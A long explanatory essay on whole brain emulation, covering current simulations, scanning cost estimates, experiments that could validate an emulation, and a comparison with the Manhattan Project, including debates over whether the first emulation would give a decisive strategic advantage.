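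In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026), the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault explains that most of the demonstrations whose code he could find don't run a full loop from the senses through the brain to movement. The Beat Saber fly had learned one track, couldn't play others and made little use of what it saw. Other programmers trained a flexible controller on top of the connectome, or let training change the connectome itself. A program with enough adjustable parts can learn a game whether or not it includes a fly's wiring. Mineault states flatly that nobody has uploaded a fly, which is hard to reconcile with Eon's claim to have emulated a fly's brain.

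For mice there are only models of brain regions. In 2020 Billeh and colleagues built a model of a column of visual cortex, with about 52,000 detailed neurons, and tuned it until its firing rates resembled those of real mice. Three years later Rimehaug and colleagues found that even though its firing rates were realistic, the model didn't reproduce the pattern of electrical currents measured across the layers of the cortex. They improved the match by changing the connection strengths and adding feedback from other areas.

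In 2024, Lu and colleagues at Fudan University in China published a simulation with 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has. It ran on about 14,000 graphics processors at up to 1/65 of real speed, slowing to about 1/120 when the neurons fired most. But the researchers had no wiring diagram, so they inferred the connections from MRI scans of one team member's brain. The smallest unit in those scans was a cube three millimeters on a side, which holds around two million neurons. The simulated neurons also had only about 600 synapses each on average, which Asimov Press puts at a fifth to a tenth of the real number.

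Lu and colleagues tuned the simulation to brain scans taken while a person looked at pictures. Its activity correlated with the real scans at 0.75 across the cortex. That is a reasonable result for a model of blood flow in large regions, but it provides almost no evidence about whether individual neurons behave correctly. The Fudan work does show that computers can already handle networks with this many neurons, if slowly. The human brain's wiring and the settings of its neurons are still missing.

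### How much detail is enough?

In *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, davidad argues for leaving most of a cell's biology out of an emulation. People can react quickly, so neurons must respond even more quickly. In so short a time, chemicals can't drift much farther than the tiny gap at a synapse. Any fast signal that doesn't cross a synapse must therefore be electrical, and voltage differences in tissue exist only across membranes. davidad concludes that thinking depends on what happens at membranes and synapses, so an emulator can ignore gene regulation and the cell's internal scaffolding.

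Davidad thinks emulation may require more than a wiring map. Neurons' membranes contain proteins that turn chemical signals into electrical ones and shape how each neuron fires. He bets that at least dozens of kinds of these proteins differ in ways that matter, and he would want to know how densely each kind is packed in every part of every neuron. He put the chance that these proteins will be an obstacle at about 70 percent, and the chance that glia, the brain cells that aren't neurons, will be one at about 30 percent. Glia can affect how synapses transmit and how fast signals travel, but few researchers study them. He offered both percentages as hunches.

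The neuroscientist Sebastian Seung is more hopeful. He has suggested that the human brain has only a few hundred types of neuron, which researchers could recognize by shape, and that each type behaves in roughly the same way wherever it occurs. Davidad doubts this because he thinks memories are stored partly in the number of receptors at particular synapses, and two neurons of the same type can have learned different things. Given Holler's finding about synapse size, the cheaper approach could still work if size also reveals the number of receptors. Davidad says that finding out would require measuring the receptors directly in samples from every area of the brain.

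The worm experiments cast doubt on a premise of the speed argument, because they suggest that chemistry outside the synapse is fast enough to matter in at least one animal. Randi and colleagues found that many rapid effects between neurons depend on the release of neuropeptides, which can act outside synapses. The human brain may be different, since a worm is only a millimeter long and relies unusually heavily on such signals.

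Several readers of the dialogue raised the more basic objection that most of what people value in a mind takes minutes or longer, which is plenty of time for chemical changes to play a part. One gave the example of a worm, which can learn to prefer a new temperature by adjusting the chemistry inside a neuron. This process requires new proteins and takes several hours, and a scan of membranes and synapses could miss the resulting memory entirely.

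A weaker form of Davidad's argument still holds. An emulator could hold every slowly changing variable at its value at the moment of the scan. This frozen emulation would have no plasticity, so it could respond for a short time but could not learn or form memories. Davidad has said many times that uploads made by any process he knows of would probably have this limitation.

The dialogue compares such an upload to the patient H.M., who after brain surgery could no longer form new memories of events. The upload would be more impaired than H.M., because all its synapses would be frozen. Synapses in the rest of H.M.'s brain kept changing, and he could still learn new physical skills.

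A frozen emulation, which couldn't rewire itself, might still be able to do some kinds of thinking. One reader observed that people can imagine an upside-down purple tree and immediately answer questions about it without rewiring anything. Another suggested considering a gold medalist at the International Mathematical Olympiad who is scanned on the way into the exam. Perhaps the frozen copy would do nearly as well as the person. But the medalist got good at such problems through months of practice, and the copy could never get good at anything else. Similarly, a frozen copy of a leading physicist would know a great deal of physics but be unable to build on it. Davidad thought that frozen emulations might still be useful if people can break large problems into short, separate pieces, but he wasn't sure that they can. He no longer works on uploading, partly because he doesn't think it would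 save the world even if emulations could learn.

Researchers haven't agreed on whether an emulation that can't learn would count as success. The minimum requirements on the website of Zanichelli and colleagues include nearly all the neurons, an accurate connectome, varied cell types and realistic timing, but not plasticity, so an emulation could meet them without being able to learn. Schons, one of the survey's authors, includes plasticity in his own list for Asimov Press, along with hormones and some cells that aren't neurons, and says that no existing model has everything on it.

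Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain for AI safety research, published a broader criticism in November 2023, *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering*. Sandberg and Bostrom hoped that a brain could be copied without reverse engineering it, meaning without working out what each piece does and how. Byrnes is pessimistic about that approach.

The case for understanding the brain before emulating it is largely practical. If researchers know that a group of cells keeps time, they can replace its chemistry with any clock that runs at the same rate. If they don't know, they have to copy every detail that might matter, and when the copy behaves wrongly they have little idea which detail they missed. A reader of the davidad dialogue similarly argued that without a theory, nobody can tell whether it is safe to treat two kinds of receptor as one.

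People who write emulators for old computers don't need to understand the programs those emulators run, but they do need to know exactly what the processor does with each instruction. Neuroscientists don't have an equally exact description of what neurons do. Until they do, Byrnes has the stronger argument. Researchers may never need to know how a whole brain produces a memory, but they will need to understand its parts well enough to know what they can safely leave out.

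### An experiment that could settle some of this

Fermi could calculate k, the multiplication factor, from a small graphite cube because a theory connected what he could measure with what he wanted to know. Emulation currently has no equivalent of k. Researchers can measure many things, including the size of synapses, the density of receptors and the firing of neurons, but they have no formula that turns these measurements into a forecast of whether a complete emulation would work. They also haven't agreed on how good the forecast would have to be.

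The nearest thing to one would be a score for how well a model built only from a scan predicts what the living animal did. Researchers could obtain it from a small brain, and Zanichelli and colleagues recommend a program of this kind for worms, zebrafish larvae and fruit flies. A full version would go roughly like this:

1. Record nearly every neuron in a living animal as it behaves, and also while researchers use light to switch chosen neurons on and off.
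2. Preserve and scan the same animal, labeling the proteins most likely to matter.
3. Repeat this with enough animals to learn how structure relates to activity.
4. Scan a new animal, build a model from the scan alone, and compare its predictions with recordings that the modelers haven't seen.
5. Remove details from the model one at a time, and see how much worse the predictions become.

Researchers need to switch neurons on and off to learn which ones affect others, because two neurons that fire together may be influencing each other or may both be following a third. Testing every pair in a fly would be impractical. Pospisil and colleagues note that only about 0.01 percent of pairs are directly connected, so researchers could test only those and cut the work about ten-thousandfold. This assumes that neurons without a direct connection have little direct effect on each other, but the worm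 experiments show that this isn't always true.

The closest thing to this experiment involves a single zebrafish larva. Researchers from Harvard, Janelia and Google recorded about 70,000 of its neurons for two hours, under nine sets of conditions, and then scanned its brain. They expected to finish the wiring map in 2026, which will allow the first serious attempt to predict activity across most of a vertebrate's brain from its own wiring. But they took only one reading a second, and data from one fish can't show whether a rule learned from one brain works in another. An early attempt to improve the predictions by adding data from two other fish failed, though that may just be because the method was immature.

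Memory has to be tested separately. A participant in the davidad dialogue suggested checking whether an uploaded worm remembers where it had learned to look for food. Researchers could train some animals and not others, scan them all, and ask a second team to tell from the emulations alone which animals had been trained. If the second team succeeded, the scans would have captured a memory. To test plasticity, researchers could then teach the emulations and some living animals the same new task and compare how they learned it.

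Davidad also proposes using organoids, small clumps of human brain cells grown in a dish. They can be thin enough for a microscope to see every neuron, so researchers could record an organoid's activity, scan it and try to reproduce that activity. Using human cells is an advantage over using a fish, but an organoid has no behavior to check.

If wiring and cell shape alone gave good predictions, a crash program could skip the protein labels and scan much faster. If labels proved necessary, researchers would at least know which ones to develop. The worst result would be poor predictions even with every known factor included. Researchers would then be in something like Fermi's position in 1934, with good equipment and puzzling data, and a larger budget would mostly buy more of the same data.

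Success in a small animal wouldn't show that the same approach works in humans. Fermi could extrapolate from a cube to a reactor because neutrons and uranium are the same in both, but brains differ more between species. Mineault notes that wiring is very similar from one fly to the next and determines much of what the fly's brain does, whereas much of the mammalian cortex gets its function from learning. A rule that works in flies might therefore fail in the parts of a human brain that people most want to copy. The mouse would be the next test, but researchers could check the model against only the small fraction of mouse neurons they can record.

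## Could money and urgency make emulation arrive much sooner?

Money could make scanning a brain much faster. Technicians can cut the tissue into blocks and image them separately, so twice as many microscopes would finish in about half the time. Money would do less to speed up the research that has to come first, because researchers often need the result of one experiment before they can design the next. Most detailed cost estimates are for scanning, and for a human brain they range from about $3 billion to more than $100 billion.

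### Pricing a scan

Davidad had been citing a figure of about $100 billion for the microscopes. In *Does davidad’s uploading moonshot work?*, the host asked him to get there by multiplying a few numbers together, which he said he hadn't done before. His sum went like this:

1. The human central nervous system has a volume of about 1,400 cubic centimeters.
2. Expansion microscopy would swell the tissue 11-fold in each direction. Its volume would grow about 1,330-fold, to 1.9 cubic meters.
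3. A light-sheet microscope, which illuminates one thin layer at a time, covers about 10,000 cubic micrometers a second. That is a cube of swollen tissue about a fiftieth of a millimeter on a side.
4. One microscope would need 1.9 × 10¹⁴ seconds, or about six million years.
5. Finishing in ten years would take about 600,000 microscopes.
6. At $200,000 each, they would cost $120 billion.

The deadline is a choice, and the clearest way money could speed up the project is by paying for more microscopes. Finishing in five years would take 1.2 million of them, at $240 billion, excluding research and running costs. The host estimated that the whole plan would take about 15 years and $500 billion, and remarked that this wasn't an easy sell.

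Mass production would lower the price. A participant in the dialogue assumed that each doubling of output makes a microscope 20 percent cheaper. Going from one microscope to 600,000 takes about 19 doublings, so the last ones would cost 1.4 percent as much as the first. But $200,000 is today's price, after manufacturers have had years of practice. If they have already made about 4,000, reaching 600,000 takes only seven more doublings, and the last ones would cost about a fifth of today's price, which is still a large saving.

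Davidad's cheaper plan uses a synchrotron, a particle accelerator that produces very intense X-rays. X-rays penetrate deeply, so a synchrotron can image a thick piece of tissue without slicing it. Scanning currently takes about 600 seconds per cubic millimeter, and davidad assumes that research will make this ten times faster. The images are too coarse to show the exact size of a synapse, so the brain would still have to swell to 1.9 cubic meters. At the faster speed, scanning that volume would take about 3,500 years on one beamline, a station where the X-rays reach a sample. Davidad rounds this to 3,000 years, which 300 beamlines could complete in ten. At $10 million each, they would cost $3 billion.

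Without the tenfold gain in speed, the price would be about $30 billion. Davidad calls the gain uncontroversial and has seen claims that a hundredfold gain is feasible. His other assumption is more doubtful. A synchrotron can distinguish very few protein labels, so the plan works only if researchers can infer each receptor's density from the synapse's size and the neuron's shape and location. Testing that would require labeled samples, so the $3 billion plan needs most of the same research on labels as the $120 billion plan, although it avoids labeling a whole brain.

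Estimates of X-ray speed also vary enormously. According to the dialogue, the researcher Logan Collins thinks that a synchrotron could scan a human brain in about a year. Davidad attributed a factor of about ten in the gap between the two estimates to the coarser images in the lower one. He guessed that the remaining factor of about 300 came from optimism about combining several improvements, which nobody has yet done.

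### Why the estimates differ so much

The 2026 forum memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that scanning a human brain would cost about $100 billion with electron microscopes, or about $4 billion with an improved form of expansion microscopy. To compare these figures with davidad's, the table lists the volume of brain tissue, measured before any expansion, that each machine would scan in a year.

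| Estimate | Brain scanned per machine per year | Machine-years for a human brain | Cost of equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidad, expansion microscopy | 0.2 mm³ | 6 million | $120 billion |
| Davidad, synchrotron | 400 mm³ | 3,500 | $3 billion |
| Memo, electron microscopy | 6 mm³ | 190,000 | about $100 billion |
| Memo, improved expansion microscopy | 75 mm³ | 16,000 | about $4 billion |

The two estimates for expansion microscopy differ thirtyfold in price, almost entirely because they are based on different microscopes. A recent method called LICONN already images about 1.3 cubic millimeters a year, several times faster than davidad assumed. The memo's estimate is based on engineers combining LICONN's tissue preparation with optics that are 56 times as fast. Those optics exist, but their resolution is still too low to trace every neuron.

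So a small team that built one such microscope could save the project more than $100 billion, which is a good reason not to order 600,000 of the current kind.

Some of the assumptions are optimistic. By the memo's estimate, scanning equipment loses its value over three to five years, in which case davidad's project would have to buy its microscopes at least twice. Davidad suspects that dozens of proteins matter, but the $4 billion figure covers only one round of labels, which can show four to six. Labeling 20 proteins would mean scanning everything four or five times, at a cost of $16 billion to $20 billion.

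The sums in the table exclude proofreading. Experts spent more than 3.5 hours per neuron correcting the map of a piece of human cortex. At that rate, a whole human brain would take about 300 billion hours, by the memo's calculation. Google's PATHFINDER software, released in 2025, cuts human proofreading by a factor of about 80, according to Asimov Press. Even with that reduction, a whole brain would take nearly two million years of full-time work. Anyone who prices a human scan in the billions is assuming that software will soon do almost all the proofreading.

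Emulation may well arrive much sooner, because estimates of the cost and time to map a mouse brain have already fallen a long way. A 2023 report for the Wellcome Trust estimated that imaging a mouse brain would cost $200 million to $300 million and proofreading it another $7 billion to $21 billion, and that the work could take 17 years. In a 2026 essay for Asimov Press, Schons thinks a mouse map is possible in about five years for $100 million, though he later puts the cost in the low hundreds of millions. He credits PATHFINDER, better expansion microscopy, and protein "barcodes" from the nonprofit E11 Bio that give each neuron its own color. Nobody has yet mapped a mouse brain at the new price. But a government that had started a crash program in 2023 might have spent billions of dollars on proofreading that software was about to take over.

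Schons also gives budgets and dates for complete emulations, including the recordings and modeling. He calls these figures optimistic, and the later ones assume that an emulation of a small brain has already succeeded.

| Brain | Cost | Date | Error bars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly or zebrafish larva | about $100 million | in 3 to 8 years | none given |
| Mouse | about $1 billion | 2030s | 10 times the cost, 10 years later |
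| Human | tens of billions of dollars | late 2040s | 10 times the cost, 20 to 50 years later |

At the upper end of those error bars, a human emulation would cost hundreds of billions of dollars and arrive in the 2090s. A tenfold overrun has precedent, since the Manhattan Project cost about 15 times its original estimate.

Schons extrapolates from the mouse that the first human wiring map alone would cost about $100 billion at current equipment prices. His total for a whole emulation is lower, so it seems to rely on prices falling before the 2040s. That total is also for a generic emulation, which would be assembled from many brains and would not copy any particular person's memories or character. A map of one person's brain might cost as much to make and would have to be far more exact.

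### How these sums compare with the Manhattan Project

American prices have risen by roughly half since 2008. The Manhattan Project's $22 billion in 2008 dollars is therefore about $33 billion today, and the $98 billion that Stine gives for Apollo is about $150 billion.

The bomb looks much more expensive when measured against the economy. Stine calculates that the Manhattan Project and Apollo each peaked at 0.4 percent of gross domestic product. American GDP is now a little over $30 trillion, so the same share would be about $125 billion a year. One year of spending at that level would buy all of Davidad's 600,000 microscopes. Buying them over ten years would cost $12 billion a year, or about 0.04 percent of GDP.

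The United States could afford any of these scans, including the most expensive. The harder problem would be spending the money well. Fewer than 5,000 people work on brain emulation, even counting overlapping areas of neuroscience, hardware and software, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. A budget of $125 billion a year would be at least $25 million per person. The memo estimates that even $1 billion is 10 to 50 times what the field now spends in a year, and argues that the field couldn't absorb it quickly because hiring and training people and building laboratories takes years.

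Groves had a similar shortage of specialists, but most of his workers built and ran factories. An emulation program could staff its scanning in the same way. On the memo's figures, scanning a human brain in one year would take 1,500 to 4,000 workers at the peak, including those who build the microscopes, while the Manhattan Project employed about 125,000. Davidad's plan is larger, and a participant in the dialogue imagined 100,000 technicians. In either case, the program could train technicians fairly quickly but would have more trouble finding people who can work out why a model of a brain is wrong.

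### What has to happen in sequence

A well-funded program could sensibly do a lot of work in parallel. It could pay for several ways of labeling proteins, as Groves paid for several ways of enriching uranium. It could also raise and scan many animals instead of one, and develop proofreading software while other teams build microscopes.

Other steps take time regardless of funding. Technicians have to preserve the tissue, soak it in chemicals, wait for the gel to set, swell it and stain it. A laboratory can process thousands of blocks in parallel, but each takes days, and preparing a whole brain takes at least several weeks, according to the memo.

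Working out the rules of plasticity takes longer. The most direct method is to grow neurons in a dish, stimulate them, preserve them after a set time and examine their molecules. Preserving a neuron kills it, so each one gives a single reading, and researchers need many neurons to see how a change unfolds. According to the memo, a million readings would cost about $100 million, and 100 million would cost $5 billion to $10 billion, which could be more than the cost of the scan. Nobody knows how many readings researchers will need. New neurons also take one to three months to mature, and more money won't shorten that time.

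The next step is validation. A human scan destroys the brain, so the team can't go back and label another protein if it later discovers that it should have. It would want to scan at least one mouse first, build the emulation and check its behavior. According to the memo, a cautious team might also try monkeys.

The memo's estimate of how short all this could be assumes that a superintelligent AI arrives tomorrow and does all the thinking. Learning the rules for neurons would take 3 to 12 months, testing on mice 2 to 4 months, and scanning a human another 2 to 4. By the memo's estimate, the total would be about six months if nearly everything worked the first time, but it could easily be more than a year.

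This is much shorter than Schons's two decades. If chemistry and cell growth were the only obstacles, a rich government could have an emulation within a few years. The delay comes from finding out what to measure. Researchers have to scan a brain, build a model, discover that it behaves wrongly, work out why, and scan another brain with better labels or at a higher resolution. Nobody knows how many times they will have to do this.

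The zebrafish project described in the previous section gives an idea of how long one round takes now. It began in 2019 and has cost more than $10 million, and its researchers expected to finish the wiring map in 2026. Ten consecutive rounds at that pace would take about 70 years. The memo allows two months for a round with mice, under very favorable conditions, and ten of those would take less than two years. So money could help a lot by shortening each round. It could also pay for several rounds at once, but only when researchers have several good guesses about what is missing and can test each one without waiting for the result of another.

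Starting the big scan early is also riskier than building Oak Ridge early was. Groves could feed slightly enriched uranium from a disappointing plant into another plant, because uranium 235 is the same whichever plant it comes from. A million blocks of brain tissue scanned with the wrong labels would still yield a wiring map, but perhaps not an emulation. One participant in the dialogue said that a fast project pays salaries for fewer years but is more likely to miss something and have to redo the work.

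### How much AI could help

Davidad ranked the parts of the work by how soon AI would speed them up:

1. Tracing neurons through images, which AI had been accelerating since about 2017.
2. Modeling how a nervous system behaves, given its wiring.
3. Aiming microscopes more cleverly, so that they get the same information from fewer measurements.
4. Designing the microscopes and the machines that prepare tissue.
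5. Managing the manufacture, repair and replacement of the whole fleet.

The host concluded that building things, running experiments and figuring out what is missing would limit the pace. A participant said that when an emulation disagrees with the living tissue, the fault could be in the simulator, the scan or the original recording. If none of those is wrong, the researchers have left out something about the brain. AI assistants could check the simulator, scan and recording at the same time, but the participant doubted that they could identify an omission, and worried that researchers would keep adjusting a bad model until it happened to fit.

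That was in 2023, and AI has since become much better at research, so this doubt is weaker now. Even when AI can't find the missing piece, it may help researchers return to the question more often. The host pointed out that a team that now asks what it is missing a few times a week might ask a few times a day if everything else were automated. This wouldn't work for experiments that need a new batch of neurons, though.

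Some tests need no tissue. Sandberg has proposed a "neural pretty printer", which would turn an artificial neural network whose workings are known into a realistic model of tissue. Researchers would generate fake scans of the model and see whether their methods could recover the original network. This would catch many software errors cheaply, but it could never reveal a biological process that the pretty printer's programmers didn't know about.

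Schons expects AI to help a great deal in some areas, but he is skeptical that the gains will multiply across dozens of interdependent steps. Chemistry and physics limit the speed of many of those steps, and learning to handle brain tissue takes years of practice.

The memo argues that rapid progress in AI is a reason not to spend much now. It predicts that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across cognitive work, will arrive before emulation and then redo most of the research people had done. It estimates that spending $1 billion on emulation before AGI would shorten the wait for emulation after AGI by only about half a month. That estimate depends on guesses about how much early research would still be useful, so it shouldn't be given much weight. The memo also acknowledges that spending hundreds of billions of dollars, as companies now do on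 AI, would make emulation arrive meaningfully sooner. The argument against a smaller program is fairly strong for someone who expects AGI within a few years, but weak if AGI takes decades, because people would have to do the early research themselves.

### Large programs that governments have tried

The closest thing to a crash program for emulation has been the European Union's Human Brain Project. In 2009 Henry Markram, a neuroscientist in Lausanne, said in a talk that a detailed model of the human brain was possible within ten years. In 2013 the European Commission chose his proposal as one of two flagship projects, with a planned budget of about €1 billion over a decade. Its most famous aim was to simulate a human brain on a supercomputer.

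Many neuroscientists thought this was premature. In July 2014 more than 150 of them sent the Commission an open letter that criticized the project's science and management and threatened a boycott, and hundreds more signed later. The immediate cause was a decision to cut cognition research from the project's core, but critics had long objected that nobody knew enough about the brain to say what a simulation should contain. In 2015 a mediation committee agreed with much of the criticism, and Markram lost his leading role. The project turned toward brain atlases, databases and computing tools that other researchers could use. It ended in September 2023, having spent about €600 million without simulating a human brain.

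The Human Brain Project's budget was only about 2 percent of the Manhattan Project's in today's money, so its failure to simulate a brain doesn't show what a real crash program could do. But researchers disagreed mainly about whether the project's goal made sense, not about a lack of money. The large budget made the disagreement worse because a single plan affected hundreds of laboratories, and researchers had no agreed test to show who was right. A bigger program started today would also lack such a test.

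The Human Genome Project shows how well money can work when everyone agrees on the product. It began in 1990 with a budget of about $3 billion and 15 years to read the roughly three billion chemical letters of human DNA. Anyone could check how many letters it had read and how accurately, and different laboratories could take different stretches. Researchers spent much of the first several years making maps and improving their methods, and read most of the sequence near the end.

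Urgency helped too. In 1998 the scientist Craig Venter announced that a new private company, later called Celera, would sequence the genome in about three years. The public project moved up its schedule and concentrated its work in a few large centers. The two groups announced rough drafts together in June 2000, and the public project declared its sequence complete in April 2003, two years early. About 8 percent of the genome was still missing, mostly repetitive stretches that were hard to read, and researchers didn't finish those until 2022.

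Scanning a brain could go the same way, as Sandberg expected when he estimated that it would take about a decade from a serious start. A wiring map is a defined product, and its cost per neuron is easy to track. That cost has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm to roughly $100 for small animals today, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. Schons calculates that mapping a human brain for $1 billion would require cutting the cost to about one cent per neuron. A finished map would still complete only the first of the three steps in emulation.

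Recent American programs have mostly chosen similarly well-defined goals. IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services, funded the MICrONS map of mouse cortex. It hoped that studying the brain would improve machine learning, but the program's clearest success has been the map itself. BRAIN CONNECTS, which the National Institutes of Health launched in 2023, aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to have the infrastructure for a complete mouse map by 2033. This ten-year period of preparation is far less hurried than the Manhattan Project's work at Oak Ridge.

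Researchers at Stanford are working on a different product, which they call a digital twin. They trained an AI model on recordings of neurons in the visual cortex of mice watching films, and it can predict how those neurons will respond to new images. A model like this can be very useful for experiments, and it improves as researchers add recordings, so more funding helps. But it learns mainly from activity, which limits it to the small part of a brain that researchers can record.

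### Starting with small brains

The people who know the most about the costs generally don't recommend buying large numbers of microscopes now. Schons would first spend about $100 million on brains with fewer than a million neurons, recording and scanning many flies or young fish with one standard process in place of today's scattered projects. Researchers could then test which details improve an emulation, and study plasticity, hormones and cells other than neurons.

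In parallel, Schons wants to spend tens of millions of dollars studying how to infer a neuron's activity from its structure and molecules, which will be necessary for emulating a larger brain. He would wait until an emulation of a small brain succeeds before spending about $1 billion on a mouse, and would spend tens of billions on a human only after that.

Zanichelli and colleagues recommend much the same order, but they would also develop cheaper tools for mammals from the start. They think academic laboratories will need help from startups and from focused research organizations such as E11 Bio. A focused research organization is an independent team that builds one tool or dataset and has the engineers and money to finish it.

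Davidad gave a similar answer to the question about General Groves and the $1 billion. He said he would start several focused research organizations and find a technical leader for each. Two of their projects would be rival ways of labeling proteins. One would wash each set of labels out of the tissue before adding the next. The other would attach several dyes to each label to give it its own combination of colors.

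He would also build a synchrotron beamline just for brains, to test whether the hoped-for gains in speed are real. Other teams would grow organoids with a variety of human neurons, finish emulating the worm, and use machine learning to derive equations for the neurons' activity from a scan. He would buy only "a handful" of light-sheet microscopes. He listed two long shots for recording living brains: magnetic fields and tiny implants that communicate by ultrasound.

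Most of this is research. The item most like Groves's factories is a project to design, but not build, robotic assembly lines for making microscopes. A participant in the dialogue suggested increasing the number of microscopes in steps, from 6 to 60, 600 and 6,000, as the method succeeded on larger test systems and small brains. The team could stop or change the design at any step.

Schons's first stage looks more like the small American uranium experiments of 1940 and 1941 than the Manhattan Project that followed, and it would cost about 0.3 percent as much as the Manhattan Project in today's money. An impatient government could fund several competing versions of that stage at once, which would probably bring the first human emulation forward by more than ordering 600,000 microscopes early would.

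## Would the first emulation be a single decisive product, as the bomb was?

A working human emulation could be decisive because it is software, and running more copies would take only more computers. But at today's prices those computers would cost far more than hiring people. Researchers would also probably reach a human emulation through a long series of partial successes, and no single test would settle whether it worked.

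### The bomb and the American monopoly

Observers at the Trinity test knew within seconds that the bomb worked. When the blast wave arrived, about 40 seconds after the flash, Fermi dropped scraps of paper and estimated from how far they moved that the force equaled 10,000 tons of TNT. The official figure is about 21,000 tons, but even his rough estimate was enough to confirm that the test had succeeded.

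The United States then had a monopoly but few bombs. Groves had expected to deliver about three a month if the war went on. Production slowed sharply after the war ended, and the stockpile was 2 bombs at the end of 1945, 9 in mid-1946, 13 in mid-1947 and 50 in mid-1948. The military stored them in pieces, and a crew of 39 needed more than two days to assemble one.

The Soviet Union tested its own bomb on August 29, 1949, a little over four years after Trinity. American intelligence had thought 1953 the most likely date. The Soviet device closely copied the American plutonium bomb, whose design the physicist Klaus Fuchs had passed to Soviet intelligence from inside Los Alamos.

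Historians disagree about how much power its nuclear monopoly gave the United States. Gar Alperovitz argued in *Atomic Diplomacy* (1965) that the bomb made American leaders more confident in confronting the Soviet Union over Eastern Europe. But the Soviet Union kept its hold on Eastern Europe, and it blockaded West Berlin in 1948, before it had a bomb of its own. David Holloway concluded in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that the monopoly probably made Stalin more careful to avoid war, but also less willing to compromise, because he was afraid of looking weak.

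In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom calls a lead large enough to dominate all rivals a "decisive strategic advantage." The American monopoly on the atomic bomb never gave the United States such an advantage in practice, because the country had few bombs for most of those years and little desire for another war.

Some of Bostrom's colleagues think emulation could give its first owner a much bigger lead than the bomb gave the United States. His book is mainly about machines that greatly exceed human abilities, and *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, an online study guide, lists emulation as one of five routes to them.

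### What copying could do

Every bomb needed its own plutonium or uranium 235, whereas a second copy of an emulation would need only a computer. The second copy would also start with everything the first had learned.

Carl Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, described how an owner could use such copies. People do their best work during only the part of the day when they are rested and interested. The owner could save an emulation in that state, start a fresh copy for each short task, and delete that copy afterward. Shulman thought this might multiply output several times for tasks that take less than about an hour.

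The owner could also teach thousands or millions of copies in different ways, keep the ones that learned best and delete the rest. Copies of one saved emulation begin with the same motives, so the owner could test the loyalty of some exhaustively in staged situations and then trust the others, as long as it replaced them before experience changed their motives.

All this requires emulations that are willing to be deleted. Shulman calls a group of related emulations that will sacrifice themselves for shared aims a superorganism. He thinks some people already hold views that would make them suitable. In a survey of philosophers, more than a third accepted or leaned toward the view that a person would survive if a machine destroyed their body and built an identical one elsewhere, and slightly fewer thought the person would die. Someone who believes the person survives might regard deletion as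 no worse than forgetting an evening. Others might accept deletion the way soldiers accept the risk of death.

Whether a productive workforce leads to world power depends mostly on economic growth. Shulman cites economic models in which an economy run by emulations doubles every few weeks. One country could then gain most of the world's economic and military power, and might be able to disarm the others. He adds that a society of superorganisms might be frighteningly willing to fight, because it could replace its members with copies even if retaliation destroyed 90 percent of them.

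In an online debate two years earlier, Shulman had described a leading nation doing something like this through a Manhattan Project, scanning only a few carefully chosen and loyal people. He also offered a simple formula for how the project's lead might grow:

ds/dt = h · e(s)

Here s is the total research on improving emulations, measured in researcher-years, and h is the amount of hardware the project has. e(s) is the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run, which rises as research makes emulations more efficient. If e rises in proportion to s, total research doubles at regular intervals, and ten times as much hardware makes those intervals one tenth as long. If e levels off because the easy improvements are gone, research continues at a steady rate.

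The economist Robin Hanson, on the other side of the debate, thought researchers would quickly make emulations much cheaper to run and then find further savings hard to come by. He also doubted that the first project could be much more than a year ahead of the next. He expected investors to rush in after the first success, and he couldn't imagine many different ways to emulate a brain, so competitors would probably already be using similar methods. In his view, emulation would spread because it lowered costs, as other technologies do, whereas nuclear weapons are good only for war. *Shulman On Superorgs*, his later reply to the paper, treats it as extra support for a belief he had already argued against, that a single powerful mind will soon rule the world.

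Hanson's answer is less reassuring than it sounds, because in his own models the economy doubles every few weeks. If a leading country's economy doubled every month while its rivals' stood still, a year's lead would make it about 4,000 times larger. With a doubling time of ten years, the same lead would make it about 7 percent larger. Hanson could reply that such rapid growth would begin only after emulations became cheap, by which time several projects would have them. That seems right, but it means that the price of running an emulation matters as much as who makes the first one.

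An emulation would also be easy to steal. After Fuchs passed on the bomb's design, the Soviet Union still had to build a reactor and make its own plutonium, whereas a thief who copied an emulation would have the finished product. The 2026 forum memo on emulation and AI puts the data for a human emulation's synapses at 3 to 5 petabytes. A 100-gigabit-per-second commercial line could carry 4 petabytes in less than four days. The thief would then need only enough computers to run the emulation, and companies sell those openly.

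In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) argue that the danger depends on computer security. Emulation looks comparatively safe if owners can keep control of their processors, and open research makes it safer. If attackers can easily take processors over, emulation is more likely to destabilize relations between countries, and openness may make things worse. They tentatively recommend open science and open-source software, whereas Groves ran the Manhattan Project in secret.

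### The last technology to arrive

Emulation needs computers, scans and models of brain cells, as Hanson noted in a talk on its economics. Whichever is ready last sets the date of the first emulation and strongly affects how suddenly the world changes.

If computing power is the last requirement to be met, researchers would know how to emulate a human before they could afford the hardware. They would emulate smaller animals in the meantime, so everyone would have plenty of warning, as Sandberg points out. The first human emulations would be expensive and perhaps slow, since slower emulations need less computing power. No owner could run many of them, and any other rich government or company could buy the same machines. In Sandberg's simulated futures, $1 million buys at most one emulation when computing comes last, and sometimes only a thousandth of one.

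If neuron modeling is the last part of the technology to be solved, computers will already be cheap. The field might have seemed stuck for decades, and governments might have stopped paying attention. Once someone found the missing rules for how neurons behave, anyone with a brain scan could run large numbers of emulations almost immediately. Sandberg calls this spare computing capacity "overshoot". In the most tightly clustered half of his results, $1 million paid for fewer than 1,000 emulations, but in the upper quarter it paid for billions. He wasn't sure how seriously to take such extreme results, which came from futures where the brain is unexpectedly simple and computing is extraordinarily cheap.

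If scanning is the last technology to arrive, the models and computers will already be ready when the first brain is scanned. The first few people scanned could become the templates for a very large number of emulations, which would give whoever chose them a great deal of influence. A workforce copied from three people would also share those people's blind spots. This case looks the most like the Manhattan Project in 1942, because a government would know what it lacked and could get it sooner by building more scanning machines.

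Scans could also accumulate while researchers were still developing the models. Eckersley and Sandberg think it might be safer for scanning to come first, because there would be more people to emulate once the models worked. They are less confident of this than of their view that emulation would be safer if it arrived sooner, while processors are slower.

The table gives the share of Sandberg's futures in which each technology came last. He ran the model with two records of past computer prices.

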